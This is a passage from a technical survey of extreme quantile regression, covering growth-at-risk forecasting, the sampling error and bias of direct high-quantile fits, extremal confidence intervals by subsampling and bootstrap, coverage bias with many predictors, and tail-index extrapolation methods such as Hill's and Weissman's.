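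The mean was the only changing feature of the growth distribution that they could estimate precisely, and financial variables added very little to forecasts once real indicators were in the model. In their reading, markets price the risk of a recession only once it is visible. The first months of the Covid-19 pandemic were a partial exception, because the model with financial variables picked up the direction of the change sooner, but no model came near predicting the size of the collapse.

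Adrian and colleagues describe how the quantiles of growth and financial conditions moved together over four decades, and the critique accepts that credit spreads and growth move in opposite directions around recessions. The papers disagree about whether anyone could have used the relationship in advance, and on that point the critique has the more relevant evidence. Later work has tried to recover some predictive power. *Understanding Growth-at-Risk* offers a model of an economy that switches between distinct regimes as an explanation for the quantile results. Eguren-Martin, Kösem and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard index is the wrong predictor because it summarises financial data without regard to growth. They build a separate index for each quantile of growth and report considerably better out-of-sample forecasts of the distribution than those of competing models. Credit and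 risk indicators carried most of the information about the downside, while leverage moved more with the median. This is the most direct answer to the critique so far, although they still have to estimate the weights of the index for the 5 per cent quantile from the same few recessions.

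## Fitting extreme quantiles directly: bias, variance and confidence intervals

About ten quarters of data determine the growth-at-risk estimates, and many regressions at high levels depend on similarly few observations. The simplest approach is to fit the high quantile directly, by minimising the pinball loss at that level, and attach a confidence interval. Whether this works depends mainly on np, the expected number of exceedances. The usual intervals rely on a normal approximation to the estimate's distribution and become unreliable when np is small.

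### The standard error of a sample quantile

Take n independent observations without predictors, and write q for the true τ-quantile. Each observation falls at or below q with probability τ, so the share of the sample at or below q has mean τ and variance τ(1 − τ)/n. The sample quantile is the point where this share reaches τ. If the share at q happens to be too low by a small amount δ, the sample quantile must lie above q. It lies higher by about δ/f, where f is the density of the outcome at q, because moving up by one unit takes in a further share f of the distribution. Dividing the standard deviation of the share by f and squaring gives

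variance of the sample quantile ≈ τ(1 − τ)/(n f²).

The variance of a sample quantile at level τ is approximately τ(1 − τ)/(nf²), where n is the number of observations and f is the density at that quantile. In the tail, τ(1 − τ) shrinks, but f² shrinks faster, so the variance grows. With 1,000 standard normal observations, the standard error is 0.040 at the median and 0.118 at the 0.99-quantile.

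For a power law the formula becomes much simpler. If Pr(Y > y) = c · y^(−1/ξ), differentiation gives a density of p/(ξq) at the quantile with exceedance probability p. Substituting this for f gives

standard error / q ≈ ξ√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ ξ/√(np).

With ξ = 0.5, n = 1,000 and p = 0.01, the expected number of exceedances is ten and the relative standard error is 16 per cent.

| Expected exceedances, np | ξ = 0.25 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 |
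|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 30 | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| 10 | 8% | 16% | 32% |

The sample size n and the exceedance probability p affect the difficulty of estimation only through their product np, the expected number of exceedances, so the 0.99-quantile of 1,000 observations is as hard to estimate as the 0.9999-quantile of 100,000. Reducing the error from 16 to 5 per cent requires ten times as many exceedances.

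Predictors make the estimate noisier. If the errors have the same distribution at every x, the variance of the fitted quantile at x is the variance above multiplied by x′M⁻¹x, where M is the population average of xx′. This factor is 1 at the average of the predictors and grows with distance from it. Its population average is d, the number of coefficients, so a model with nine coefficients is, on average, about as noisy as a single sample quantile with a ninth of the exceedances.

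### The plateau at the sample maximum

The formula breaks down completely once np is below 1, because the pinball loss is then smallest at the sample maximum, whatever the exact level τ. The slope of the loss is the share of the sample at or below the guess, minus τ. Between the two largest observations, that share is 1 − 1/n, which is less than τ when np is below 1, so the loss keeps falling until the guess reaches the maximum. Above the maximum, the share is 1 and the loss rises.

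Linear quantile regression also reaches a plateau, where raising the quantile level further does not change the fit. The fitted surface then lies on or above every observation and, subject to that, is as low as possible at the average of the predictors.

Richards and Huser (2024), in *Extreme Quantile Regression with Deep Learning*, measured the resulting error in a simulation without predictors. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 observations from each of four distributions with increasingly heavy tails: normal, gamma, lognormal and Fréchet with ξ = 1/3. They used empirical quantiles to estimate the true quantiles at levels from 0.99 to 0.99999. The estimates were reasonable up to 0.999, which is 1 − 1/n, and became increasingly biased beyond it.

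The size of the bias depends on the tail. At the 0.99999 level, the estimate is the largest of the 1,000 observations. For the standard normal distribution, this maximum averages 3.24 and the true quantile is 4.26, so the average estimate is 24 per cent too low. For the Fréchet distribution, the maximum averages 13.5 and the true quantile is 46.4, a shortfall of 71 per cent.

Smoother versions of the empirical quantile do not help, because they are weighted averages of observed values and cannot exceed the largest one. Richards and Huser also fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the observations above each sample's 0.95-quantile. These estimates were much less biased at high levels and usually more accurate, although their spread grew quickly with the level. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) puts the limit of ordinary quantile regression at almost the same point, an exceedance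 probability of 1/(n + 1).

### A common tail that predictors shift and stretch

Just short of the plateau, the data still contain some information about the quantile, and the question is how much. For a regression, the answer requires a model of how the tail depends on x. In *Extremal quantile regression*, Chernozhukov assumes that one can subtract some linear function x′β₀ from the outcome so that the remainder, U, has the same tail at every x up to a constant factor:

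Pr(U > z, given x) ≈ K(x) · Pr(U₀ > z) for large z,

where U₀ is a reference variable with tail index ξ. In a power-law tail, multiplying the exceedance probability by K multiplies the quantile by K^ξ. The model also requires quantiles that are linear in x, so K(x)^ξ must itself be a linear function, x′c. This gives

Q(1 − p|x) ≈ x′β₀ + (x′c) · Q₀(1 − p),

where Q₀ is the quantile function of U₀. The predictors shift the tail through β₀ and stretch it through c. If ξ = 0.5 and a predictor doubles the scale x′c, any given very large value of U becomes four times as likely.

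The approximation applies only to the tail, so the same predictor can raise the median while lowering both the lowest and the highest quantiles. This cannot happen in textbook models where predictors shift and stretch the whole distribution, because each predictor's effect then either rises or falls steadily with the quantile level. The theory also covers exponential and bounded tails, with slightly different formulas.

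Chernozhukov assumes that the predictors can change the scale of the tail but not its index, so ξ is the same for every case. This follows largely from linearity. *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes* proves that in a linear quantile model, x can affect the level of an extreme quantile but not the rate at which the tail decays. Stock returns would violate the assumption if ξ increased in a crisis, making their tails heavier. Chernozhukov also requires that extreme outcomes not cluster in time and that the predictors stay within a bounded region, which in practice may mean dropping cases with outlying x.

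In November 2026 Chernozhukov posted a revision of the paper with small corrections to signs and notation after an audit of the proofs with Google's Gemini. The main theorems did not change.

### Two limit laws

For an intermediate quantile, where np grows without limit, Chernozhukov proves that the estimated coefficients are approximately normal. The density f is hard to estimate in a tail, so the theorem measures scale by the gap between two quantiles, one with exceedance probability p and a lower one with exceedance probability mp, for example with m = 2. In a power-law tail this gap is q(1 − m^(−ξ)). At the average of the predictors, the standard error is

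gap · ξ/(1 − m^(−ξ)) / √(np),

provided that the predictors do not stretch the tail. Putting in the gap gives ξq/√(np), the same as before.

For an extreme quantile, np stays at a fixed number k however large the sample becomes. The law is easiest to see without predictors, where the k-th largest of n observations estimates the quantile with p = k/n. The true probability of exceeding that observation is random. In large samples it is about Γₖ/n, where Γₖ is the sum of k independent exponential variables with mean 1. Since Q(1 − p) grows like p^(−ξ),

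estimate / true quantile ≈ (k/Γₖ)^ξ.

Γₖ has mean k and standard deviation √k, so for large k the ratio is close to 1 and its standard deviation is about ξ/√k, as in the normal case. For small k the distribution is skewed, because an unusually small Γₖ can make the estimate several times too high, while an unusually large one can only lower it towards zero. The table compares the two laws for ξ = 1, the tail index of the Cauchy distribution, and gives estimates as multiples of the true quantile.

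| k | Median estimate | Middle 90%, extreme value law | Middle 90%, normal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.07 | 0.55 to 2.54 | 0.26 to 1.74 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.64 to 1.84 | 0.48 to 1.52 |
| 40 | 1.01 | 0.79 to 1.32 | 0.74 to 1.26 |
| 60 | 1.01 | 0.82 to 1.25 | 0.79 to 1.21 |

With k = 5, the median estimate is 7 per cent too high. This median bias depends partly on convention, because when np is a whole number, every value between the (k + 1)-th and the k-th largest observation minimises the pinball loss. Taking the lower end of this range changes the median error from +7 to −12 per cent.

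With predictors, the extreme value law has no simple formula, but it can be simulated. Each simulation generates a long list of artificial extremes, where the i-th equals Γᵢ^(−ξ) · xᵢ′c and xᵢ is drawn from the distribution of the predictors. It then fits a quantile regression that leaves about k of these extremes above the fitted surface. The distribution of the fitted coefficients across many simulations approximates their sampling distribution.

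In *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models*, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2011) checked the extreme value and normal laws against 10,000 simulated samples of 200 Cauchy observations, with 5, 40 and 60 expected exceedances. The extreme value law was very close to the true distribution in all three cases. The normal law was clearly worse at 5 and 40 exceedances and comparable only at 60. Sixty exceedances out of 200 corresponds to the 0.7-quantile, which is not extreme, so with a tail this heavy the normal approximation is poor over a large part of the distribution.

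Chernozhukov had earlier run a similar comparison for a regression with five coefficients, 500 observations and 12.5 expected exceedances. The extreme value approximation nearly matched the true distributions of the estimated intercept and one estimated slope, while the normal approximation did not capture their skewness and thick tails. The extreme value approximation used the true tail parameters, which a forecaster would not know, so the result supports the theory but does not show that an interval usable in practice would do as well.

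### Exceedances per regressor

The rule of thumb that the normal approximation needs about 30 expected exceedances applies to samples without predictors. Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val adapt it to regression using a simple case. Suppose the d predictors are indicators that split the sample into d equal groups. Each coefficient is then the sample quantile of a group with n/d observations and np/d expected exceedances. They suggest using the extreme value law when np/d is below about 30.

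With seven coefficients and 1,000 observations, this rule requires 210 exceedances, so the normal intervals are safe only up to τ = 0.79. Using them at τ = 0.99 would require 21,000 observations. The growth-at-risk regression has about three exceedances per coefficient.

The threshold is rough. In Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val's simulations with continuous predictors, normal intervals did as well as extreme value intervals from about 15 to 20 exceedances per coefficient. An indicator for a small group needs far more data. If it marks 2 per cent of the sample, only about 2 per cent of the exceedances help estimate its coefficient, however few other predictors there are. They therefore recommend computing both kinds of interval and treating a large difference between them as a sign that the quantile is extreme. The extreme value law approaches the normal as k grows, so little is lost by using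 it where the normal law is adequate.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The bootstrap is the usual way to get a confidence interval without a formula. It draws n observations from the data with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times to see how much the estimate varies. This fails for the sample maximum. A resample omits the largest observation with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37 per cent, so about 63 per cent of resamples reproduce the maximum exactly and none exceeds it. The true sampling distribution of the maximum is continuous and extends well above the observed value.

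A larger sample does not solve the problem, because the 63 per cent hardly changes with n. The k-th largest observation has a milder form of the same problem, because its resampled values jump between a few of the top observations. Peter Bickel and David Freedman published a proof of the failure in 1981.

Another standard method, subsampling, draws smaller samples of size b without replacement. This avoids the repeated values, but the k-th largest of b observations estimates a lower quantile than the k-th largest of n. With ξ = 0.5 and b = n/10, it is lower by a factor of about three. Conventional subsampling compares each subsample's estimate with the full-sample estimate, so in a heavy tail it would mostly measure this gap. It also requires knowing how the error scales with the sample size, which depends on the slowly varying factor in the tail. That factor cannot be estimated consistently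 without further assumptions.

### Self-normalized intervals

Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val remove the unknown scale by dividing the error by a gap between two estimated quantiles. Without predictors, their self-normalized statistic for an upper tail is

Z = √(np) · (Q̂(1 − p) − Q(1 − p)) / (Q̂(1 − p) − Q̂(1 − mp)),

where the hats mark estimates and m is above 1. It works like a t-statistic, with the gap in place of the estimated standard deviation. The gap remains random even in large samples, but the scale of the outcome cancels. For an extreme quantile, the distribution of Z then depends only on ξ, k and m:

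Z → √k · (Γₖ^(−ξ) − k^(−ξ)) / (Γₖ^(−ξ) − Γₘₖ^(−ξ)).

In a regression, the fitted coefficients replace the quantiles in the numerator, and the denominator is the gap between the two fitted surfaces at the mean of the predictors. Their default is m = 1 + (d + 5)/(np), which gives the lower quantile d + 5 more expected exceedances than the target. This difference exceeds d, so the two fits cannot coincide.

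Extremal subsampling estimates the distribution of Z from the data. The version in the overview by Chernozhukov and colleagues has these steps:

1. Choose a subsample size b, for example 50 + √n, and a number of subsamples, for example 500.
2. Draw each subsample without replacement if the observations are independent. For a time series, take b consecutive observations, to preserve the dependence between them.
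3. In each subsample, fit the quantile with exceedance probability np/b, so that it has the same number of expected exceedances, np, as the target has in the full sample.
4. Compute the subsample's version of Z, using the full-sample estimate at exceedance probability np/b as the true value.
5. Use the quantiles of the 500 results as estimates of the quantiles of Z.

The method depends on the fourth step. Suppose that n = 1,000 and p = 0.005, so that np = 5 and b = 81. The subsample fits then have an exceedance probability of 5/81, or 0.062. About 62 observations in the full sample lie above that level, so the centre is estimated far better than the target. In theory, b must grow with n while b/n tends to zero. In practice, the two papers cap the exceedance probability in the subsamples at 0.2 to keep the fits in the tail.

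Write c(0.05), c(0.5) and c(0.95) for the estimated quantiles of Z, and s for the gap divided by √(np). The 90 per cent interval runs from

Q̂(1 − p) − c(0.95) · s to Q̂(1 − p) − c(0.05) · s,

and the median-corrected estimate is Q̂(1 − p) − c(0.5) · s, which in large samples is as likely to be too high as too low.

For example, suppose there are no predictors, ξ = 0.5, np = 9 and the estimated quantile is 40. The default m then gives the lower quantile 15 expected exceedances, and a typical gap is 9, so s = 3. The limit law has c(0.05) ≈ −5.8, c(0.5) ≈ 0.25 and c(0.95) ≈ 2.9. The median-corrected estimate is 39.3, and the interval runs from 31 to 57. A normal interval with the same ξ would run from 29 to 51. The correction to the estimate is tiny, but the interval extends considerably higher than the normal one, where the true quantile would lie if the estimate understated the risk.

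The extremal bootstrap replaces the subsamples with artificial data. It draws n exponential variables E with mean 1 and turns each into an outcome

Y* = (x′γ) · (E^(−ξ) − 1)/ξ,

using the observed predictors and estimates of ξ and the scale coefficients γ. These outcomes have the right kind of tail, and their true quantiles are known exactly. Refitting the regression to many artificial samples and computing Z each time gives its distribution. The outcomes need not resemble the real ones in the centre, because only the tail affects Z.

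The choice between the methods depends on how far the tail model can be trusted. The bootstrap can be more accurate if the model holds, but it requires an estimate of ξ, such as the Hill or Pickands estimate. Subsampling works without one and allows for dependence over time, so Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend it for regression. Both methods quantify the uncertainty of a direct fit. When np is well below 1, that fit is the same at every such level and can be far too low, so Chernozhukov and colleagues extrapolate from a lower quantile instead.

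### Coverage in simulations

Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val tested the subsampling intervals on regressions with seven coefficients and 500 observations. The errors followed either Student's t distribution with 1, 3 or 30 degrees of freedom, or a Weibull distribution, which is bounded on the side they studied. They computed 90 per cent intervals in 1,000 simulated samples at quantile levels with 5 to 250 expected exceedances.

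With t-distributed errors, the subsampling intervals covered the true coefficients close to 90 per cent of the time. Normal intervals covered them too rarely, and their coverage worsened as the tail became heavier and there were fewer exceedances. Even with 30 degrees of freedom, where the errors are nearly normal, normal intervals were too narrow at the most extreme levels, because the distribution of an extreme estimate is skewed for any tail index.

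With Weibull errors, the normal intervals were too wide when the errors piled up near their limit (ξ = −1) and too narrow when they thinned out towards it (ξ = −1/30). The subsampling intervals' coverage again stayed near 90 per cent. The median correction barely changed the accuracy of the coefficients except when the errors piled up near a finite limit, so the method mainly improves the intervals rather than the estimates.

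These results are encouraging, given that the most extreme level had less than one expected exceedance per coefficient, but the simulated data satisfied the theory's assumptions, including a common tail index and no clustering.

### Stock returns and birthweights

In an application to financial risk, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val used 1,000 daily returns of Occidental Petroleum, an American oil company, from 1996 to 1998. The predictors were the previous day's returns on oil, the Dow Jones index and the stock itself, each split into gains and losses. With the intercept, the model has seven coefficients.

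With loss as the outcome, a fall in the market on the previous day significantly raised the highest quantiles but not the central ones. A fall in the stock itself raised both the extreme and the moderately high quantiles. A fall in the oil price had no significant effect, but its confidence interval was so skewed in the far tail that a large reduction in losses remained possible.

Normal intervals were much narrower than the extreme value ones at exceedance probabilities below 0.15, in either tail. A probability of 0.15 gives 150 expected exceedances, or about 21 per coefficient, which agrees well with the rule of thumb. Chernozhukov and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,738 daily Citigroup returns from 2009 to 2015, again with seven coefficients, but mainly at exceedance probabilities below 0.05, where 0.05 corresponds to about 12 exceedances per coefficient.

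The second application concerned infants born to black mothers in the United States in June 1997. Earlier studies of the same data had covered birthweights between 2,000 and 4,500 grams. Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val looked at the lowest 2.5 per cent, with quantiles between about 250 and 1,500 grams.

The sample was large, so for most coefficients the normal intervals were at most 15 per cent narrower than the extreme value ones. The exception was the coefficient for mothers without prenatal care, where the normal interval was half as wide as the extreme value one. This group had only 635 mothers, so about 16 exceedances are expected at an exceedance probability of 0.025. The extreme value interval ran from no effect to a very large one of −800 grams.

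Two of the estimates were surprising. Smoking had a strong negative effect on typical birthweights but no visible effect on extremely low ones. Abrevaya's earlier analysis had found that smoking did most harm at low quantiles, so the pattern at moderately low birthweights did not continue into the far tail. Extreme birthweight quantiles were also markedly higher for mothers whose first prenatal visit came in the second or third trimester than for those who went in the first.

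Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val suggest that mothers who felt confident of a good outcome may have been more likely to smoke or to delay their first visit. For the late visits, timing is a simpler explanation. Most infants below 1,500 grams are born long before term, and a mother whose first visit was in the third trimester must still have been pregnant then, so her group excludes the earliest births. A valid confidence interval does not correct for this kind of selection. *Fixed-k Inference for Conditional Extremal Quantiles* (2019) studied very low birthweights again with a different method and found main effects with the same signs as in earlier studies based on parametric models, though some differed in size.

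### Under-coverage from many predictors

All of these results hold the number of predictors fixed while the sample grows. If the number of predictors is a noticeable fraction of the sample size, the fitted quantile is also systematically too low, in the sense that outcomes exceed it too often. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, derived the size of the effect. For a level τ above 0.5, d predictors and n observations, the share of new outcomes at or below the fitted quantile is roughly

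coverage ≈ τ − (τ − 1/2) · d/n.

At τ = 0.9 with ten observations per predictor, coverage is about 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86, so new outcomes exceed the fitted quantile about 14 per cent of the time instead of the nominal 10 per cent.

The theorem assumes that the linear model is exactly correct, the predictors are normally distributed, and the errors are independent of the predictors. The errors must have a smooth density but can otherwise follow any distribution, so a heavy tail does not change the formula. The result holds in the limit where d and n grow together at a small, fixed ratio d/n, for regression with no penalty on the coefficients.

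The under-coverage comes mainly from errors in the estimated slopes, which make the fitted quantile too high for some cases and too low for others. In an upper tail the density falls as the outcome rises, so an estimate that is too high gains less coverage than one that is too low by the same amount loses. For an exponential outcome with mean 1 at τ = 0.9, an estimate that is 0.5 too high covers 93.9 per cent of outcomes and one that is 0.5 too low covers 83.5 per cent, which average to 88.7 per cent. Errors in the intercept can raise or lower coverage, but Bai and colleagues prove that the slope errors have the larger effect in their setting.

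At high levels, τ − 1/2 is close to 1/2, and the formula implies that the true exceedance probability is about p + d/(2n). Exceedances are then too frequent by a factor of 1 + d/(2np), which again depends on the number of exceedances per predictor. With 30 exceedances per predictor, the excess is under 2 per cent, and with five it is 10 per cent. In simulations with 100 predictors, this first-order approximation was accurate for almost every ratio d/n at τ = 0.8, but only for small ratios at 0.9 and 0.95.

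Bai and colleagues also fitted 0.9-quantiles to six real data sets, using a linear model and neural networks. The table shows the coverage on new cases for four of the data sets.

| Outcome | Predictors | Observations | Linear | Network, 64 units per layer | Network, 512 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle hire | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% |
| Medical spending | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% |
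| School achievement | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% |
| Crime rates | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% |

The linear models' coverage came close to 90 per cent, as expected with so many observations per predictor. On a medical data set cut down to five observations per predictor, the linear model's coverage fell to 87 per cent. The first-order formula gives 82 per cent, so it overstated the shortfall in this case.

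The neural networks did much worse, and the larger ones did worst. The theorem does not cover them, but a related result for linear models is consistent with this. When a linear model has many more predictors than observations and the errors are symmetric, gradient descent leads to a fit that passes through every training point. Its coverage is close to 50 per cent whatever the target quantile level, and it gives practically the same forecast for the 0.99-quantile as for the median.

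These experiments used networks without special protection against overfitting, and later work offers corrections. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, estimate a model's coverage on cases left out of the fit and adjust its predictions accordingly. Leaving out each case would normally mean refitting the model n times. They avoid most of this refitting by using a link between the left-out coverage and the dual variables of the linear programme, which a solver can produce along with the coefficients. Their estimates remain consistent when d/n approaches a constant, the setting in which the uncorrected quantile covers too little.

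## Extrapolating from moderate quantiles with a tail index

Extrapolation estimates an extreme quantile from an intermediate one. The forecaster fits the intermediate quantile by ordinary quantile regression, then multiplies it by the ratio of the intermediate exceedance probability to the extreme one, raised to the power of the tail index ξ. Most of the difficulty lies in estimating ξ.

### Hill's estimator and Weissman's formula

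Suppose there are no predictors and the upper tail is an exact power law, Pr(Y > y) = c · y^(−1/ξ). Setting this probability equal to p and solving for y gives Q(1 − p) = (c/p)^ξ. The constant c is unknown, but it cancels when one quantile is divided by another:

Q(1 − p) / Q(1 − p₀) = (p₀/p)^ξ.

One quantile in the tail and the value of ξ therefore determine all the quantiles beyond it.

To estimate ξ, choose a threshold u within the power-law region. Given that Y exceeds u, the formula for the tail implies

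Pr(ln(Y/u) > s, given Y > u) = e^(−s/ξ).

The logarithm of Y/u thus has an exponential distribution with mean ξ, and its average over the observations above u is the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ. Bruce Hill proposed this estimator in 1975. The usual threshold is the (k + 1)-th largest observation. With the observations in descending order, Y₍₁₎ ≥ Y₍₂₎ ≥ …, Hill's estimator is

ξ̂ = (1/k) · the sum of ln(Y₍ᵢ₎ / Y₍ₖ₊₁₎) for i = 1, …, k.

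An exponential variable has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so the standard error of ξ̂ is ξ/√k.

Ishay Weissman's formula, from 1978, takes the threshold as the estimate of the quantile with p₀ = k/n and extrapolates from there:

Q̂(1 − p) = Y₍ₖ₊₁₎ · (k/(np))^ξ̂.

This is the generalized Pareto quantile formula with the scale σ fixed at ξu. Fixing the scale leaves one parameter to estimate instead of two, which reduces noise but requires the tail to be a pure power law above the threshold.

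For example, let n = 1,000, k = 50, ξ = 0.5 and c = 1, and let the target be p = 0.0005, so that the expected number of exceedances in the sample is 0.5. The true quantile is √2,000, or 44.7, and the starting quantile, at p₀ = 0.05, is √20, or 4.47. The ratio k/(np) is 100, and 100^0.5 = 10, so the formula gives the true quantile if ξ̂ is exactly right. But the standard error of ξ̂ is 0.07. An estimate one standard error too low multiplies the starting quantile by 7.2 instead of 10 and gives 32, while one that is too high by the same amount gives 62.

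A direct fit at this level returns the largest observation, which falls between 18 and 140 in 90 per cent of samples. Weissman's estimate falls between about 26 and 79, so it is still imprecise, but much less so.

### How the error grows with distance

Taking logarithms of Weissman's formula gives

ln Q̂(1 − p) = ln Y₍ₖ₊₁₎ + ξ̂ · ln(k/(np)).

For an exact power law, the threshold and ξ̂ are independent. The first term has variance of about ξ²/k, and the second has the same variance multiplied by the squared logarithm. The relative standard error of the estimate is therefore about

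(ξ/√k) · √(1 + ln²(k/(np))).

The 1 under the square root comes from the error in the starting quantile, and the logarithm comes from the error in ξ̂. In the example, (ln 100)² is about 21, so nearly all of the 33 per cent error comes from ξ̂. The table uses the same n = 1,000, k = 50 and ξ = 0.5, with targets progressively further into the tail.

| Target p | np | k/(np) | Error of a direct fit, ξ/√(np) | Error of extrapolation |
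|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 5 | 16% | 13% |
| 0.005 | 5 | 10 | 22% | 18% |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 100 | returns the maximum | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 500 | returns the maximum | 45% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 5,000 | returns the maximum | 61% |

The direct fit's error grows with the square root of k/(np), while the extrapolation error grows roughly with the logarithm of k/(np). Far into the tail, each tenfold reduction in p adds about 2.3ξ/√k to the extrapolation error, or 16 percentage points here. Errors this large are easier to read as factors. A standard error of 61 per cent corresponds to multiplying or dividing the estimate by about 1.8.

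Velthoen, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Improving precipitation forecasts using extreme quantile regression*, prove that the error grows at the same logarithmic rate in a regression setting. Their theorem allows targets with np below 1, but the logarithm of the distance must stay small compared with √k. With k = 50, √k is 7.1, and the logarithm in the last row of the table is 8.5. The formula covers only sampling error. If the tail is not an exact power law, the estimate is also biased, and the bias usually grows with k.

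### Adding a constant to the outcome

Hill's estimator uses ratios of observations, so it depends on where zero is on the outcome's scale. Adding 10 to every observation in the example leaves the true tail index at 0.5 but lowers the typical Hill estimate to about 0.21. A temperature series would give different estimates in Celsius and in kelvin. In a regression, the predictors shift the outcome, so the estimate depends on what one subtracts from the outcome first. Hill's estimate is also always positive, even when the tail is light or bounded.

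Pickands's estimator, from 1975, avoids both problems by using gaps between quantiles, from which any added constant cancels:

ξ̂ = log₂ of [Q̂(1 − p₀) − Q̂(1 − 2p₀)] / [Q̂(1 − 2p₀) − Q̂(1 − 4p₀)].

In a power-law tail, the outer gap is 2^ξ times the inner one, so the logarithm recovers ξ. The formula also works for zero and negative ξ. In a regression, fitted quantiles at the average of the predictors replace the sample quantiles.

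The drawback is that the estimates of ξ are noisy. With ξ = 0.5 and the same 50 largest observations, the variance formula in the overview by Chernozhukov and colleagues gives a standard error of 0.55, nearly eight times that of Hill's estimator. An error of 0.55 in ξ changes the extrapolated quantile by a factor of almost 13 if the target tail probability is 100 times smaller than the one extrapolated from.

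Weissman's formula has a shift-proof counterpart too. Arnold Dekkers and Laurens de Haan proposed in 1989 to extrapolate from a quantile and the gap just below it:

Q̂(1 − p) = Q̂(1 − p₀) + [(p₀/p)^ξ̂ − 1] / [1 − 2^(−ξ̂)] · [Q̂(1 − p₀) − Q̂(1 − 2p₀)].

He, Cheng and Tong (2016), in *Estimation of extreme conditional quantiles through an extrapolation of intermediate regression quantiles*, developed a variant for linear quantile regression. It uses the gap just above the starting quantile, Q̂(1 − p₀/2) − Q̂(1 − p₀), and divides by 2^ξ̂ − 1 instead. With the true quantiles from the example, the lower gap is 1.31, the upper gap is 1.85, and both formulas give 44.7. The upper gap is closer to the target, but only 25 observations are expected to exceed its outer end, compared with 50 for the lower gap.

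### One slope for the whole tail

With predictors, the forecaster also needs to assume how the tail changes with x. In their review of the field, Wang and Li, in *Estimation of Extreme Conditional Quantiles*, set out the main options. The most restrictive comes from Wang, Li and He (2012), in *Estimation of high conditional quantiles for heavy-tailed distributions*. It assumes that above some level τ_L only the intercept changes:

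Q(τ|x) = α(τ) + x′β for every τ above τ_L,

where x leaves out the constant. If an extra unit of a predictor raises the 0.95-quantile by 2, it raises the 0.9999-quantile by 2 as well. Estimation takes four steps:

1. Estimate β by quantile regression at one high level, or pool several levels for a steadier estimate.
2. Compute the residuals eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ′β̂.
3. Apply Hill's estimator to the k largest residuals.
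4. Extrapolate the residuals and add the effect of the predictors back:

Q̂(1 − p|x) = x′β̂ + (k/(np))^ξ̂ · e₍ₖ₊₁₎.

The third step is valid because, in large samples, the largest residuals behave like the largest values of a sample drawn at x = 0, so all n cases contribute to estimating a single tail. But the intercept stays in the residuals, so the result depends on where each predictor's zero is set. Measuring age from 40 instead of from birth adds a constant to every residual and changes the Hill estimate, although the effect vanishes far enough into the tail.

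### Slopes that change with the level

Victor Chernozhukov and Songzi Du published a less restrictive method in 2008. It lets all the coefficients vary with τ and relies on Chernozhukov's tail model, in which the predictors shift and stretch a tail with a common ξ. One fits a quantile regression at exceedance probability p₀ and averages the log ratios of the outcomes that exceed their own fitted quantile:

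ξ̂ = (1/(np₀)) · the sum of ln(yᵢ / Q̂(1 − p₀|xᵢ)) over the cases with yᵢ above Q̂(1 − p₀|xᵢ).

The extrapolation multiplies the whole fitted quantile:

Q̂(1 − p|x) = Q̂(1 − p₀|x) · (p₀/p)^ξ̂.

The fitted quantiles must be positive for the ratios to make sense. Multiplying the whole quantile also scales up the shift, which does not grow with the quantile level. The resulting error is negligible only where the stretched tail is much larger than the shift.

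The two methods can disagree widely even when they start from the same fit. Suppose the fitted 0.95-quantile is 4 + 2x, both methods estimate ξ at 0.5, and the target is again p = 0.0005. The common-slope method gives 40 + 2x and the varying-slope method gives 40 + 20x. They agree at x = 0, but at x = 3 they give 46 and 100. Data near the 0.95 level can show whether slopes are rising there, but the forecaster has to assume that the same pattern continues up to 0.9995.

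Extra predictors reduce precision less than one might expect. According to Chernozhukov and colleagues, the regression version of Hill's estimator still has a standard error of ξ/√k, whatever the number of coefficients. The extra noise comes mainly from estimating the starting quantile. If the fit at some x is five times as variable as a plain sample quantile, the 1 in the error formula becomes roughly 5, and the error in the running example rises only from 33 to 36 per cent. This calculation requires many exceedances per coefficient at the starting level. Tang, Wang and Li, in *High-Dimensional Extreme Quantile Regression*, extend extrapolation to many predictors.

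Velthoen and colleagues ran a simulation that shows the benefits and risks of assuming a common slope. Their estimator replaces the straight line x′β with a smooth curve r(x), fitted by local quantile regression, but keeps the assumption that quantile curves at different high levels are parallel. They compared it with a varying-slope method by Wang and colleagues, which fits linear quantiles at a sequence of levels and applies Hill's estimator to the fitted values. The table gives the mean integrated squared error at the 0.99 level for an outcome that rises linearly with one predictor and has generalized Pareto errors with ξ = 0.25.

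| Spread of the errors | n | Parallel curves | Linear, slopes vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 500 | 2.62 | 9.04 |
| Constant | 2,500 | 0.64 | 2.04 |
| Grows with x | 500 | 5.28 | 7.75 |
| Grows with x | 2,500 | 3.23 | 1.88 |

When the spread was constant, assuming parallel curves cut the error by about 70 per cent. The assumption was wrong in the other design, where the spread grew, though only from 0.75 to 1.25 across the range of x. It still gave better estimates at n = 500, because the reduction in variance outweighed the bias. At n = 2,500 it gave worse estimates, because the extra data reduced the noise of both estimators but did not remove the bias.

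With Cauchy errors and n = 500, the parallel-curve estimator did worse than the linear one at the 0.995 level, even when its own assumptions held. Noise in the fitted smooth curve carries through the residuals into ξ̂, and extrapolation magnifies the resulting error.

### Local estimation with a kernel

Abdelaati Daouia and co-authors dropped both linearity and the common tail index in 2011. Their method estimates the exceedance probability at x from nearby cases:

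Pr(Y > y|x) ≈ the sum of K((x − xᵢ)/h) over cases with yᵢ > y, divided by the same sum over all cases.

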